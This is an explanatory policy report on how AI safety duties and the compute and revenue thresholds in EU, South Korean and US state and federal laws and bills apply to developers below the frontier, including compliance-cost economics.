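# How safety duties should scale for AI developers below the frontier

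## Developers below the frontier and the duties in question

A sub-frontier developer is a company that trains, or substantially modifies, general-purpose AI models less capable than the best in existence (the frontier). At the end of 2026, the public frontier models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Sub-frontier developers are a larger and more varied group that includes start-ups selling to banks and government departments, Chinese and European laboratories that let anyone download their models, and Amazon. Since 2023, governments and AI companies have drawn up safety duties, which are legal or voluntary obligations to assess, reduce, disclose or report a model's risks. They wrote these duties mainly for frontier developers, and people disagree about how many should apply to other developers, and in what form.

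The word "frontier" has two senses. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) defines frontier models as highly capable models that could pose severe risks to public safety. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for the most capable models. Under the first definition, a developer below the frontier would by definition pose no severe risk, so there would be little to argue about. Under the second, which is more common, a model can fall behind its rivals without losing any of its abilities, so it is a real question what duties its developer should have. The boundary is still imprecise under this second definition. The California report's examples for March 2025 included Meta's Llama 3.3 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B alongside OpenAI's o3.

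### How companies train, adapt and sell a model

A general-purpose model, or foundation model, consists of a very large set of numbers called parameters or weights. The developer first trains the model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous body of text and computer code, adjusting the weights after each error. This stage, pretraining, gives the model broad abilities but does not yet make it behave like a useful product. In post-training, the developer continues to adjust the same weights, for instance by rewarding the model when it completes a task (reinforcement learning) or by teaching it to refuse certain requests. Anyone else who has the weights can keep adjusting them with their own data, which is called fine-tuning.

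Developers can therefore build a new release on an earlier model. Moonshot, a Chinese company, built Kimi K3.1 Pro on its earlier K3 by adding large-scale reinforcement learning across hundreds of fields and replacing some of the model's internal layers, according to 问舟 (2026), in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that a developer spends on training. Laws write it as a power of ten, and the values 10^25 and 10^26 recur. A rule of thumb for pretraining is

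C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters that the model uses for each token and D is the number of tokens in the training run. The six comes from roughly two operations per parameter when the model makes its prediction and four more when the training software works out the correction. Kimi K3.1 Pro uses about 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters at a time. A model of that shape would pass 10^25 operations after some 16 trillion tokens of pretraining and 10^26 after 160 trillion. Command A+, the strongest model of the Canadian company Cohere, uses 25 billion, so a model like it would need about 67 trillion tokens to reach even the lower figure. Reinforcement learning adds further operations that the formula leaves out.

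The amount of compute used to train a model is only a rough guide to what the model can do. Anderljung and colleagues suggested a very large compute threshold as an initial way to identify models that might be at the frontier, but warned that better data and algorithms can also produce leading performance.

Developers sell or distribute the result in several ways. Many offer a chatbot or an API, which lets a customer's software send requests to a model on the developer's servers. In both cases the developer keeps the weights and can watch for misuse, change the safeguards and cut off a customer. Under private deployment, the customer runs a copy of the model on machines it controls. In an open-weight release, anyone can download the weights, run them and alter them, and the developer cannot call them back. The largest of these models need more than a single consumer machine. Kimi K3.1 Pro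 takes up about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 after heavy compression, though a company or a hosting service can easily run it.

### Who sits below the frontier

Cohere is the standard example of an enterprise developer, one that sells mainly to businesses and governments. Its platform for AI agents, *North 2*, launched in October 2026 and can run in the cloud, on the customer's premises or on "air-gapped" machines, which have no link to outside networks. Customers can run Cohere's models or others on it. Cohere offers its Command A+ model to everyone through an API and to enterprise customers through private deployment, and has released the weights under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use. In September 2026 Cohere signed an agreement to combine with Aleph Alpha, a German developer with close ties to the public sector. If regulators approve, the merged firm would employ more than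 1,000 people.

Moonshot and the Paris-based Mistral are open-weight developers. Moonshot sells access to Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own API and published the weights on 4 November 2026, twelve days after launch.

Amazon is a different kind of developer, a very large company whose own models are second-tier. It released Ergo, an open-weight model for software work and business agents, on 1 December 2026. Amazon (2026) tested Ergo on tasks from its own businesses that it had kept out of the training data. Ergo completed 65.4% of them, compared with 85.3% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 55.3% for OpenAI's previous-generation GPT-5.5.

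Firms that adapt other companies' models are the hardest to count, because they can fine-tune a model without a large budget or an announcement. Perplexity, an American search company, publicly adapted the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 in early 2025, retraining it to answer questions on which the original followed Chinese censorship and releasing the result as R1 1776. Amazon now markets Ergo partly on customers' ability to customise it with their own data. Most of these customers will change little, but some will change enough to count as developers themselves, and a rule has to define how much change is enough.

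### How far behind they are

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag in days. For each open-weight model, Raschka found the first day on which a publicly available proprietary model had matched its score on the Progress Index, a scale that the testing company Artificial Analysis uses to compare models from different dates. On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, which an earlier Claude model had reached 93 days before, and Ergo scored 323, which put it 177 days behind. These lags are close to the four-month average that Epoch AI, a research institute, has found for the best open-weight models since January 2026. The true lags may be somewhat longer, since the developers of proprietary models may have had models at these levels before releasing them.

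Kimi and Ergo are the strongest sub-frontier models, and the others trail by much more. Artificial Analysis also publishes an Intelligence Index, which combines tests in coding, science, general knowledge and office work. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reported a score of 55 for Kimi in October, against 58 for Claude Opus 5.5, then the leader. Mistral's best result is 26, for Large 4, according to Artificial Analysis' *Mistral*. Command A+ scores 6, against a median of 23 for open-weight models of similar size, according to Artificial Analysis' *Command A+*.

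Such scores are comparable only within one version of the index. When Cohere released Command A+ in May, Artificial Analysis' *Cohere launches open weights model Command A+* (2026) gave it 37, the same score as Anthropic's small Claude 4.5 Haiku. Artificial Analysis has since changed the tests, so a lower score now would not mean the model has got worse.

The gap also varies by task. In Amazon's results for DeepSWE, a test of software engineering, Kimi (77.9%) and Ergo (74.2%) scored higher than Opus 5.5 (71.3%). On Terminal-Bench Science, which tests scientific work at the command line, Opus 5.5 scored 61.2%, Kimi 35.7% and Ergo 21.3%. A developer can therefore match the leaders in one field and be far behind in another, which matters if only some abilities are dangerous.

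### The duties

Six duties come up again and again in laws, bills and voluntary policies.

- A risk framework: the developer writes, publishes and follows a document that sets out which severe risks it looks for, what findings would call for action and what the action would be.
- Dangerous-capability evaluation: the developer tests whether a model could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon or attack computer networks, usually before release and again when the model changes.
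- Protection of model weights: the developer keeps thieves from copying the trained parameters, with stronger security for more dangerous models.
- A published model report: the developer tells the public how it tested a given model, what it found and which safeguards it put in place.
- Incident reporting: the developer notifies an authority when its model has caused serious harm or come close to it.
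- Outside audit: the developer lets independent experts examine the model, or check whether the company keeps to its own framework.

Evaluation is the most technical of these duties, and much depends on the baseline. In an uplift trial, testers compare how people perform a task with and without access to a model. The result is a measure of marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what people can already do with other available models and tools. METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models, collected the companies' rules on this in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). OpenAI compared the help a novice would get from its model with the tools available in 2021. Meta asked whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic outcome. For a developer a few months behind the leaders, the two baselines can lead to opposite verdicts, because a model that matches an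 existing rival adds a good deal to the tools of 2021 but may not uniquely enable anything.

Several developers below the frontier already accept some of these duties. METR counted twelve companies with a published safety policy in December 2025, nine of them other than Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The count included Amazon and Cohere but not Mistral or Moonshot. All twelve policies provided for deployment safeguards and some form of accountability, and eleven covered the security of weights. Only nine set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which stricter safeguards apply. Cohere's policy, which concentrates on harms such as malware and discriminatory outputs, set none. The count covers only whether a policy includes a promise, not how demanding the promise is or whether the company keeps it.

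The list also fits some developers badly. An open-weight developer can protect its weights only until it releases them to the public. A company that installs its model on an air-gapped network may never learn of an incident there unless the customer reports it.

### Model, company and use

A duty can attach to a model, a company or a use. A duty on models might, for example, require whoever trains one above a given level of compute or capability to evaluate it. A duty on companies might require developers above a given revenue to publish a framework. A duty on uses applies to whoever uses AI for a certain purpose, regardless of who trained the model. Bommasani and colleagues pointed to two American states that had legislated on uses by 2025. Utah required chatbots in a variety of applications to identify themselves as synthetic, and Colorado placed a duty of care on the developers and deployers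 of automated decision systems. A law can also combine these types. California's Senate Bill 53 ties its duty to both a company and a model by requiring a "large frontier developer" to publish a framework for its frontier models.

When duties apply to models or companies, lawmakers usually sort these into tiers, each with its own set of duties, and set a threshold for moving from one tier to the next. Nobody can measure a model's risk directly, so lawmakers base the threshold on a measurable proxy such as compute, revenue or number of users.

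The choice determines which companies the rules cover first. A size-based rule would cover Amazon long before Moonshot, while a capability-based rule would cover Moonshot first, at least on the two indexes above. Cohere would rank low on both measures, but a bank that used its Command A+ model to help decide on loans could immediately fall under a use-based rule. Rules on models are also harder to apply when one company fine-tunes another's model, because both have shaped the weights and either might be responsible for the evaluation.

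### Lighter, different or equal

Those who favour lighter duties below the frontier argue that a model weaker than others already on the market adds little risk, especially of catastrophe, meaning mass casualties or very large damage. Some compliance costs are also the same whatever a company's size, so the full set of duties would place the heaviest burden on firms whose models add the least risk.

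The argument for giving enterprise developers different duties is that they know who their customers are but often cannot see what happens on the customers' machines. Duties designed for a public chatbot therefore fit them poorly, and secure installation, clear documentation and a division of responsibility with the customer matter more.

Supporters of equal duties hold that a model's danger depends on what it can do, not on how many others can do more. A model some months behind the leading ones may already have abilities that required the leaders to build safeguards. Anderljung and colleagues expected that it would become possible to identify training runs that are likely to produce dangerous capabilities even though they fall short of the state of the art.

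The answer can differ across the six duties and across kinds of developer. One can consistently hold that Cohere should report incidents exactly as OpenAI does but owe no outside audit, or that Moonshot should run the same evaluations as Anthropic while a firm that fine-tunes Kimi for a call centre runs none.

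## What laws and bills now require at each level

The main laws on general-purpose AI models come from the European Union, South Korea and three American states. All of them first apply training-compute thresholds of 10^23, 10^25 or 10^26 operations. The state laws then divide companies above 10^26 by revenue, and a federal bill introduced in July 2026 would divide them further.

### From 10^23 operations: general-purpose models in the EU

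The EU AI Act sets the lowest threshold. Since August 2025 it has placed duties on companies that offer a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever they are based. The Act defines such a model as one that displays "significant generality" and competently performs a wide range of distinct tasks. Under European Commission guidelines from July 2025, a model probably qualifies if its developer used more than 10^23 operations to train it and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. The number is only indicative, and what the model can do takes precedence. A model that only transcribes speech or plays chess is not general-purpose, however much compute was used to train it.

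By the rule of thumb for pretraining, a model like Cohere's Command A+ passes 10^23 operations after training on about 670 billion tokens, so almost every company that trains its own language model for sale exceeds that threshold.

The duties at this level cover documentation and copyright, not catastrophic risk. Under Article 53 of the EU AI Act, the developer must keep technical documentation for regulators, give businesses that build on the model the information they need, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. A developer based outside the EU must also appoint a representative there.

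Open-source developers have a partial exemption. They do not have to meet the documentation duties or appoint a representative if the licence lets anyone use, modify and pass on the model, and they publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. They still need a copyright policy and a training summary. The exemption ends once a model counts as posing systemic risk, the Act's next level.

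Small firms get less help than open-source developers. A recital of the Act (explanatory text without binding force) calls for simplified ways for small and medium-sized companies to comply. The EU's general definition of such companies covers those with fewer than 250 employees and either turnover of up to €50 million or assets of up to €43 million, which leaves out most developers with an established business. The relief affects only how a company shows that it complies, so all four duties still apply.

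### From 10^25: presumed systemic risk

Under Article 51 of the Act, the Commission presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has "high-impact capabilities", and therefore systemic risk, regardless of the developer's revenue or headcount. Article 3 defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that a model will meet it. The developer must then evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the model adequately.

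In the EU, a developer can rebut the presumption by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced models, as the think tank Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* explains. The developer has to make the case, and the Commission decides. The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 as posing systemic risk. One of the criteria is reach. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once it is available to 10,000 registered business users there, so an enterprise developer could meet that test with a modest model.

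Most developers at this level show compliance through the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI, a voluntary document that spells out the Act's general requirements. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a METR guide for laboratory staff, sets out the Code's main terms. Signatories engage independent external evaluators for each new model, unless it is similarly safe to an earlier one, and the Code recommends giving evaluators at least twenty business days of access before release. Signatories must protect their models at least against insiders and non-state outside attackers. They have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious security breach such as the theft of weights, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm. A company that declines to sign, as Meta did, must prove by other means that it complies. The Commission's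 list of signatories includes Cohere, Mistral and Amazon, but the safety chapter applies to them only if they have a model with systemic risk.

In August 2026, the Commission gained the power to fine model developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million figure is higher for any company with turnover below €500 million, so the maximum fine is a larger share of turnover for a small developer than for a large one.

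The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments in force since July 2026, did not change this structure. It postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems, such as software that scores loan applicants, to December 2027 and August 2028. Those duties depend on what an AI system is for, and the Omnibus did not postpone the duties on models. A month after it took effect, the Center for Data Innovation still gave 10^25 as the EU's threshold. The Commission's original proposal also extended some of the relief for small firms to somewhat larger companies, but mainly for the paperwork on high-risk systems. The Omnibus therefore changed little for a company that trains models, unless it also sells finished products for high-risk uses.

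### Above 10^26: South Korea and three American states

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. A government decree limits its safety duties to systems that reach 10^26 operations, are among the most advanced, and have a significant impact on people's lives or rights. Developers of these systems must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a process for monitoring and handling incidents, and submit the results to the science ministry. Companies below 10^26 must still tell users when a product uses generative AI. The ministry has promised at least a year without fines.

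California, New York and Illinois all set their compute threshold at 10^26 operations, so none of their laws reaches a developer whose largest model stays at or below that figure, whatever its revenue. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a centre-right think tank, groups the three laws around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. He argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

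California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) is the template for the other laws and bills. It defines a "frontier developer" as a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. When a frontier developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a report covering basic facts such as the model's intended uses and restrictions. It must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. It may not retaliate against employees responsible for managing risk who warn about catastrophic danger.

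A frontier developer with more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year is a "large frontier developer" and has additional duties. It must publish and follow a frontier AI framework that describes how it assesses catastrophic risk, works with third parties and secures its model weights. Every three months, it must send the state a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models. It must also run an anonymous channel for staff to raise concerns.

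Enforcement also differs between the two levels. The clause that Kodama and Chen quote sets civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but it covers only large frontier developers. A smaller frontier developer that fails to report an incident breaks the law without risking that penalty.

California legislators weakened SB 53 in response to its opponents. They raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, and excluded foundation models below the compute threshold, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 53 APCP Analysis* (2025). All three changes helped companies behind the leaders, and the last removed sub-frontier developers from the law entirely. The law's scope may not be final, since *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53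 into practice, lists which companies to cover among the first design choices California faces.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California, and requires more detailed frameworks. According to the Center for Data Innovation, the original text also applied only to models whose training compute cost at least $100 million, and it covered distilled models, which a developer trains to imitate a larger one. Amendments in March 2026 replaced both provisions with California's language. Removing the cost floor widened the law slightly, since a low training cost no longer exempts a developer. The change on distillation matters more below the frontier, because distillation can give a small model much of a large one's behaviour for a fraction of the compute, and New York no longer has a rule aimed at it.

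Illinois's SB 315 matches California's definition. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, all three states use revenue only to define a large frontier developer. A company with no revenue still has the basic duties if it trains a model using more than 10^26 operations.

### Three levels in the July 2026 FRONTIER Act

No federal statute yet covers the same ground. The most detailed tiers are in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte (R) and Lori Trahan (D) introduced on 23 July 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) recorded it as pending before the House Committee on Energy and Commerce.

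The first level again covers every developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. The count includes the original training run and any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other substantial modification the developer applies to an earlier model. These developers would have to publish a report on each new or substantially modified model and notify a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security of any critical safety incident within 72 hours. If lives were at imminent risk, they would have to alert law enforcement within 24 hours.

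The second level covers companies that, over the preceding 36 months, had gross revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. These companies would have to publish and follow a frontier AI framework, register with the Under Secretary, pay a fee, and report regularly on risks from their internal use of models. They would also have to hire an independent auditor every year, who would check only whether they follow their own framework. The third level covers companies with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period. A licensed "independent verification organization" would judge whether their framework and safeguards are good enough, with at least one report every six months.

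Both conditions must hold at each step, which puts some companies at odd levels. A start-up that had raised $5 billion and spent it on training, but sold almost nothing, would stay at the first level even if its model were as capable as any other. A company with $200 million in annual revenue and $2 billion of AI spending over three years would count as large under this bill but small in California. Amazon would go straight to the top level as soon as it began a training run above 10^26 operations, because its other businesses easily satisfy the revenue test.

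Scott Franklin, one of the bill's sponsors, said in the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way", and that the bill tied coverage to substantial investment in research and development. That is true only of the second and third levels, because the first has no financial test. A violation would cost any frontier developer, including those at the first level, up to $1 million. Each day would count as a new violation, so a report published thirty days late could in principle cost $30 million. The first-level report requires less than it appears to, because several of its items concern risk assessments "conducted pursuant to the frontier AI framework", and a first-level developer has no duty to write a framework.

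The bill's definition of catastrophic risk also affects companies behind the leaders. It covers a model's help with chemical, biological, nuclear or cyber weapons, but excludes information already publicly available in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. A developer could therefore point to a textbook or a website, but not to a rival's chatbot, to show that its model adds nothing.

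The July bill grew out of a longer discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, which was more lenient toward small companies. The Future of Privacy Forum found that the draft counted a company as a frontier developer only if its gross revenue exceeded $50 million. The draft's most disputed feature was its preemption clause, which gives federal law precedence over state law. The law firm DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that this clause could displace all three state frontier laws. The July bill kept a narrower version. According to Policy Gradients' *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, it would override new state laws on auditing, incident reporting and risk disclosure for frontier models, while mostly leaving states their authority over how people deploy and use AI.

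### The newer bills and the White House deadline

Congress had moved on by December. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compared three proposals: a revised FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system for evaluating advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. (Anthropic has circulated a fourth, weaker draft of its own, according to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*.)

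Trahan released a summary of the revised FRONTIER Act on 19 November, with the full text to follow. Obernolte, who co-led the July version, had not formally joined it by early December. The revised Act is the least prescriptive of the three. It sets no binding federal safety standards and relies on independent verification organisations.

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. It would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, under a licensing system in which independent organisations carry out the assessments. His announcement, carried by Targeted News Service, described the bill's target as "the most advanced--and most dangerous--AI development".

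The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, and the only one of the three proposals with a Republican sponsor. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external use, require models to meet government safety standards, and make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. It would also allow limits on how fast a developer's models gain capabilities. Most of it would take effect only after 18 months. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) refers to "frontier labs" and "frontier models" without giving a threshold for either.

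Hashim and colleagues sort the three proposals by how much power they would give the government, and mention no compute or revenue threshold for any of them. The effect on sub-frontier developers will depend heavily on the final definitions. If the final texts keep the 10^26 threshold, a company below it will have no duties, however strict the bill. If Congress defines advanced models by capability, some companies could go from no duties to a licence requirement in one step.

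The nearest federal deadline is 31 December 2026. The White House's SI Force has given "frontier developers" until then to hire external safety auditors, Hashim and colleagues report, without saying which companies the term includes. If the term means what it does in state law, the deadline applies to every company with a model trained using more than 10^26 operations, including small companies that California does not require to be audited. If it means the companies with the most capable models, it covers fewer companies. Under either definition, the deadline does not apply to sub-frontier developers whose models are below 10^26.

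The deadline's binding force is also doubtful. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, notes that President Trump's executive order of 2 June disclaimed any authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which ended public access to them. Washington has so far pressured leading companies individually, and developers of ordinary enterprise models have faced little of that pressure.

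### The levels side by side

The table lists the levels in order of compute. Each row adds to the duties in the previous row for the same regime. The FRONTIER Act rows describe the July 2026 text, which is not law.

| Threshold | Who is caught | Duties added |
|---|---|---|
| EU: about 10^23 (indicative) | Any developer offering a general-purpose model in the EU | Technical documentation, information for businesses building on the model, copyright policy, training-data summary. Open-source developers owe only the last two |
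| EU: 10^25 (rebuttable) | The same, whatever their revenue; the Commission can also designate models below the line | Notification, evaluation, risk reduction, incident reporting, security |
| South Korea: 10^26 | Developers of the most advanced, high-impact systems | Risk assessment and reduction, incident monitoring, results sent to the ministry |
| California, New York, Illinois: above 10^26 | Frontier developers of any revenue | Model report and incident reporting; in California, also whistleblower protection |
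| The same states: above 10^26 and more than $500 million in annual revenue | Large frontier developers | Published framework that binds the developer; in California, also quarterly summaries of risk from internal use |
| FRONTIER Act, level 1: above 10^26 | Frontier developers of any revenue | Model report, incident report within 72 hours |
| FRONTIER Act, level 2: also more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over 36 months | Large frontier developers | Framework, annual compliance audit, registration, reports on internal use |
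| FRONTIER Act, level 3: also more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over 36 months | Very large frontier developers | Continuing assessment by a licensed outside organisation |

### One company in every regime

Suppose a company with annual revenue of $300 million trained its own language model using 3 × 10^25 operations. It sells the model to banks and insurers in Europe, the United States and South Korea, mostly as private deployments.

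In the EU, the company is far above the 10^23 threshold and at three times the 10^25 threshold. It must notify the Commission and, unless it rebuts the presumption of systemic risk, meet all the systemic-risk duties. Its revenue is too high for small-firm relief, which would not lift these duties anyway. Releasing the weights would not exempt it either, because the open-source exemption does not apply at this level. The largest possible fine is €15 million, more than 5% of its revenue, whereas the maximum for a company with revenue in the billions is 3%.

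A company's best way to avoid the extra duties is to show that its model is well behind the most advanced ones. A company whose model trails as far as Command A+ does would have a strong argument, but one with a model like Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was a few points behind the leader at its release, would have a weak one. If the Commission accepts the argument, the company only has to meet the requirements on documentation, copyright and the training summary.

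South Korea's safety duties do not apply, because the model was trained with less than 10^26 operations. The company still has to tell users that its service uses generative AI. If it has no office in the country, it probably also needs a local representative, because annual sales of AI services above 10 billion won (about $7 million) are enough to trigger that duty.

The company has no duties under the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois because it does not qualify as a frontier developer. This would be true even if it had $30 billion in revenue, because the revenue test applies only to companies that have already passed the compute test. The result is the same under the July FRONTIER Act. The revised bill, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act would also exclude the company if they kept the 10^26 threshold, and the White House deadline is unlikely to apply to it.

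Laws on the use of AI still apply in both the EU and the United States. A bank that scores loan applicants with the model will come under the EU's high-risk rules in December 2027. The Center for Data Innovation points to state rules on automated decisions in Colorado and California.

The company's legal position in America would change if its next model used a little over three times as much compute. In California it would become a frontier developer and have to follow rules on model reports, incident reports and whistleblowers, but it would not need a framework. Under the $100 million line in the earlier draft of SB 53, it would have counted as large immediately. Under the July FRONTIER Act it would easily pass the revenue test for the second level, so its level would depend on whether it had spent $1 billion on AI in three years. That is about $333 million a year, more than its entire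 revenue. It would stay at the first level if it funded itself from sales, but with enough money from investors it could owe a framework, a registration and a yearly audit.

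## The case for lighter duties: cost, risk and marginal risk

A company whose largest model took 3 × 10^25 operations to train owes nothing under the American frontier laws. The argument for leaving such a company alone has three premises and a conclusion:

- A less capable model poses less catastrophic risk.
- Compliance has large fixed costs, which a company pays whatever its size.
- A fixed cost weighs more heavily on a small company than on a large one.
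- Small or trailing developers should therefore have lighter duties, or none.

The case for lighter duties covers small companies and companies whose models trail the leaders, two groups that only partly overlap. Amazon's models trail the leaders, but Amazon could afford any compliance programme, so its only argument for lighter duties is that its models pose less risk. A start-up that trained a leading model with investors' money could cite the cost of compliance but not low risk. The case is strongest for a small company whose models trail the leaders.

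Some people also worry about competition. *SB 53 FAQs*, a defence of an early version of the California bill, accepts that a patchwork of state rules could drive small developers out of business and entrench today's leading companies. It replies that the bill covered only companies worth billions.

### Weighing cost against harm

The simplest test for an exemption compares what a duty costs with the harm it prevents. A regulator should exempt a developer when

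C > (p₀ − p₁) × H

where C is the yearly cost of complying, H is the damage a catastrophe would do, and p₀ and p₁ are the yearly chances that the developer's model causes one, without the duty and with it.

Suppose a safety programme costs $5 million a year and halves the annual chance of $10 billion in damage. If that chance is 1 in 1,000, the expected damage is $10 million a year, and halving it saves $5 million, which equals the programme's cost. At 1 in 10,000 the programme saves only $500,000 a year, and the regulator should grant the exemption. At 1 in 100 it saves $50 million, ten times its cost.

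Nobody can measure such a chance directly, and Bommasani and colleagues note that experts disagree about how likely severe harm from AI is. The test still shows which facts matter. A company's revenue matters only if the cost would close the company or stop it from training models, because $5 million is otherwise the same loss of resources at a start-up as at Google. If a start-up did close or stop training, customers would lose its products and the remaining companies would face less competition, and a regulator would have to add that loss to C.

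Brock and Evans (1985), in *The Economics of Regulatory Tiering*, modelled regulators that tax a harmful activity, where administering the tax costs both the firm and the agency money. They found that when compliance costs large firms less relative to their size, lighter rules for small firms can in some circumstances make some people better off than uniform rules would, and nobody worse off.

Kaplow (2017), in *Optimal Regulation with Exemptions*, models the more usual kind of regulation, which orders firms to adopt a safer way of working. Each unit a firm produces does harm h₀ without regulation and a smaller harm h₁ with it. Complying costs a fixed sum K plus k for each unit. For a firm that would produce q units either way, regulation is worthwhile when

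(h₀ − h₁ − k) × q > K

The economic case for exempting small firms is that regulation has a fixed cost. Even when regulation prevents more harm per unit of output than it costs per unit, below some level of output the total benefit cannot cover that fixed cost.

Kaplow then shows why the case is weaker than it looks. Regulation also changes how much firms produce and whether they stay in business. A firm that barely breaks even adds almost nothing to the economy beyond its costs, yet its output still does harm, so society can gain when compliance costs close it. Higher compliance costs therefore do not always justify a higher exemption threshold, and the best threshold can be zero. Exempt firms may also cause a disproportionate share of the harm, partly because harmful activity moves to them. Kaplow's example is China, where small manufacturers under looser regulation contributed heavily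 to water pollution. (Some firms also hold down their output to stay exempt.)

The formula suits factories better than AI developers, because it assumes that harm rises with output. A catastrophic misuse needs only one user, and a company that gives away its model's weights may cause a great deal of harm while earning nothing. For AI, q should instead measure what the model can do and who can get it. The economics then supports exempting developers whose models can do little harm, who are not necessarily those with little revenue.

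Small size can even be a reason for closer supervision. Basu and Dixit (2017), in *Too Small to Regulate*, point out that limited liability caps what a small firm can lose, which makes it hard to threaten the firm with a severe enough penalty. A developer with $50 million in assets would lose at most $50 million whether its model did $100 million of damage or $10 billion. Kaplow notes that this cap on losses is a standard argument for regulating firms in advance instead of suing them afterwards, yet the firms it applies to most strongly are often exempt.

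### What compliance costs

Published estimates of compliance costs are few and rough. *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act* observes that the EU's Code of Practice says only that assessing and reducing systemic risk "merits significant investment of time and resources".

The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated the cost of complying with Article 28b, a set of duties for general-purpose models that the European Parliament proposed but that did not become law in that form. For a model trained with 10^24 operations, it assumed that five extra staff on San Francisco salaries would spend three months on internal evaluations. Each tenfold increase in compute added a third to the time. It based the cost of outside evaluation on product audits in other regulated industries, and assumed that the model would fail its first outside evaluation and need another.

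| Training compute | Internal evaluation | Outside evaluation | Documentation and quality management | Total | Share of investment in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | €362,500 | €101,000 | €360,000 | €824,000 | 1.34% |
| 10^26 | €644,000 | €410,000 | €360,000 | €1.41 million | 0.07% |

Using 100 times as much compute raises the cost by only about 70%, which supports the premise that most of the cost is fixed. The Future Society nevertheless recommended stricter rules from 10^24 operations upwards, calling the cost negligible at every level.

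That conclusion depends heavily on what counts as investment. The Future Society included the purchase of chips and a year's staff costs of €41 million. It derived the staff figure from OpenAI's spending in 2022 and applied it to every model. With a payroll of €5 million, the same duties would cost about 3.4% of the investment in a model trained with 10^24 operations. The share is far larger for a company that rents its computers. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* puts the cost of a training run of 10^26 operations at roughly $100 million in 2023. At that rate, a run of 10^24 operations would cost about $1 million, only a little more than compliance.

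Rinehart (2025), a critic of New York's RAISE Act, came to a lower figure. In *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, he estimated that an earlier version of the bill would take a frontier developer 1,070 to 2,810 hours of work in the first year and 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year. He got these numbers by asking leading language models to read the bill, and he took the spread between their answers as a sign of how unpredictable the law would be. According to AEI's *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US*, economists assessing a California privacy regulation assumed wages of $56.40 an hour on average and $100.61 for lawyers. At those rates, the first year would cost between about $60,000 and $280,000. AI safety researchers earn much more, so the true figure is probably higher.

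Outside experts are expensive too. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026) reported that AVERI, an institute that promotes independent safety audits, was raising $13 million to pay for 14 staff and two years of operations. That is about $464,000 per person per year, so four auditors would cost roughly the same for three months. AVERI is a think tank and does not sell audits, so this is only a guide to what such experts cost.

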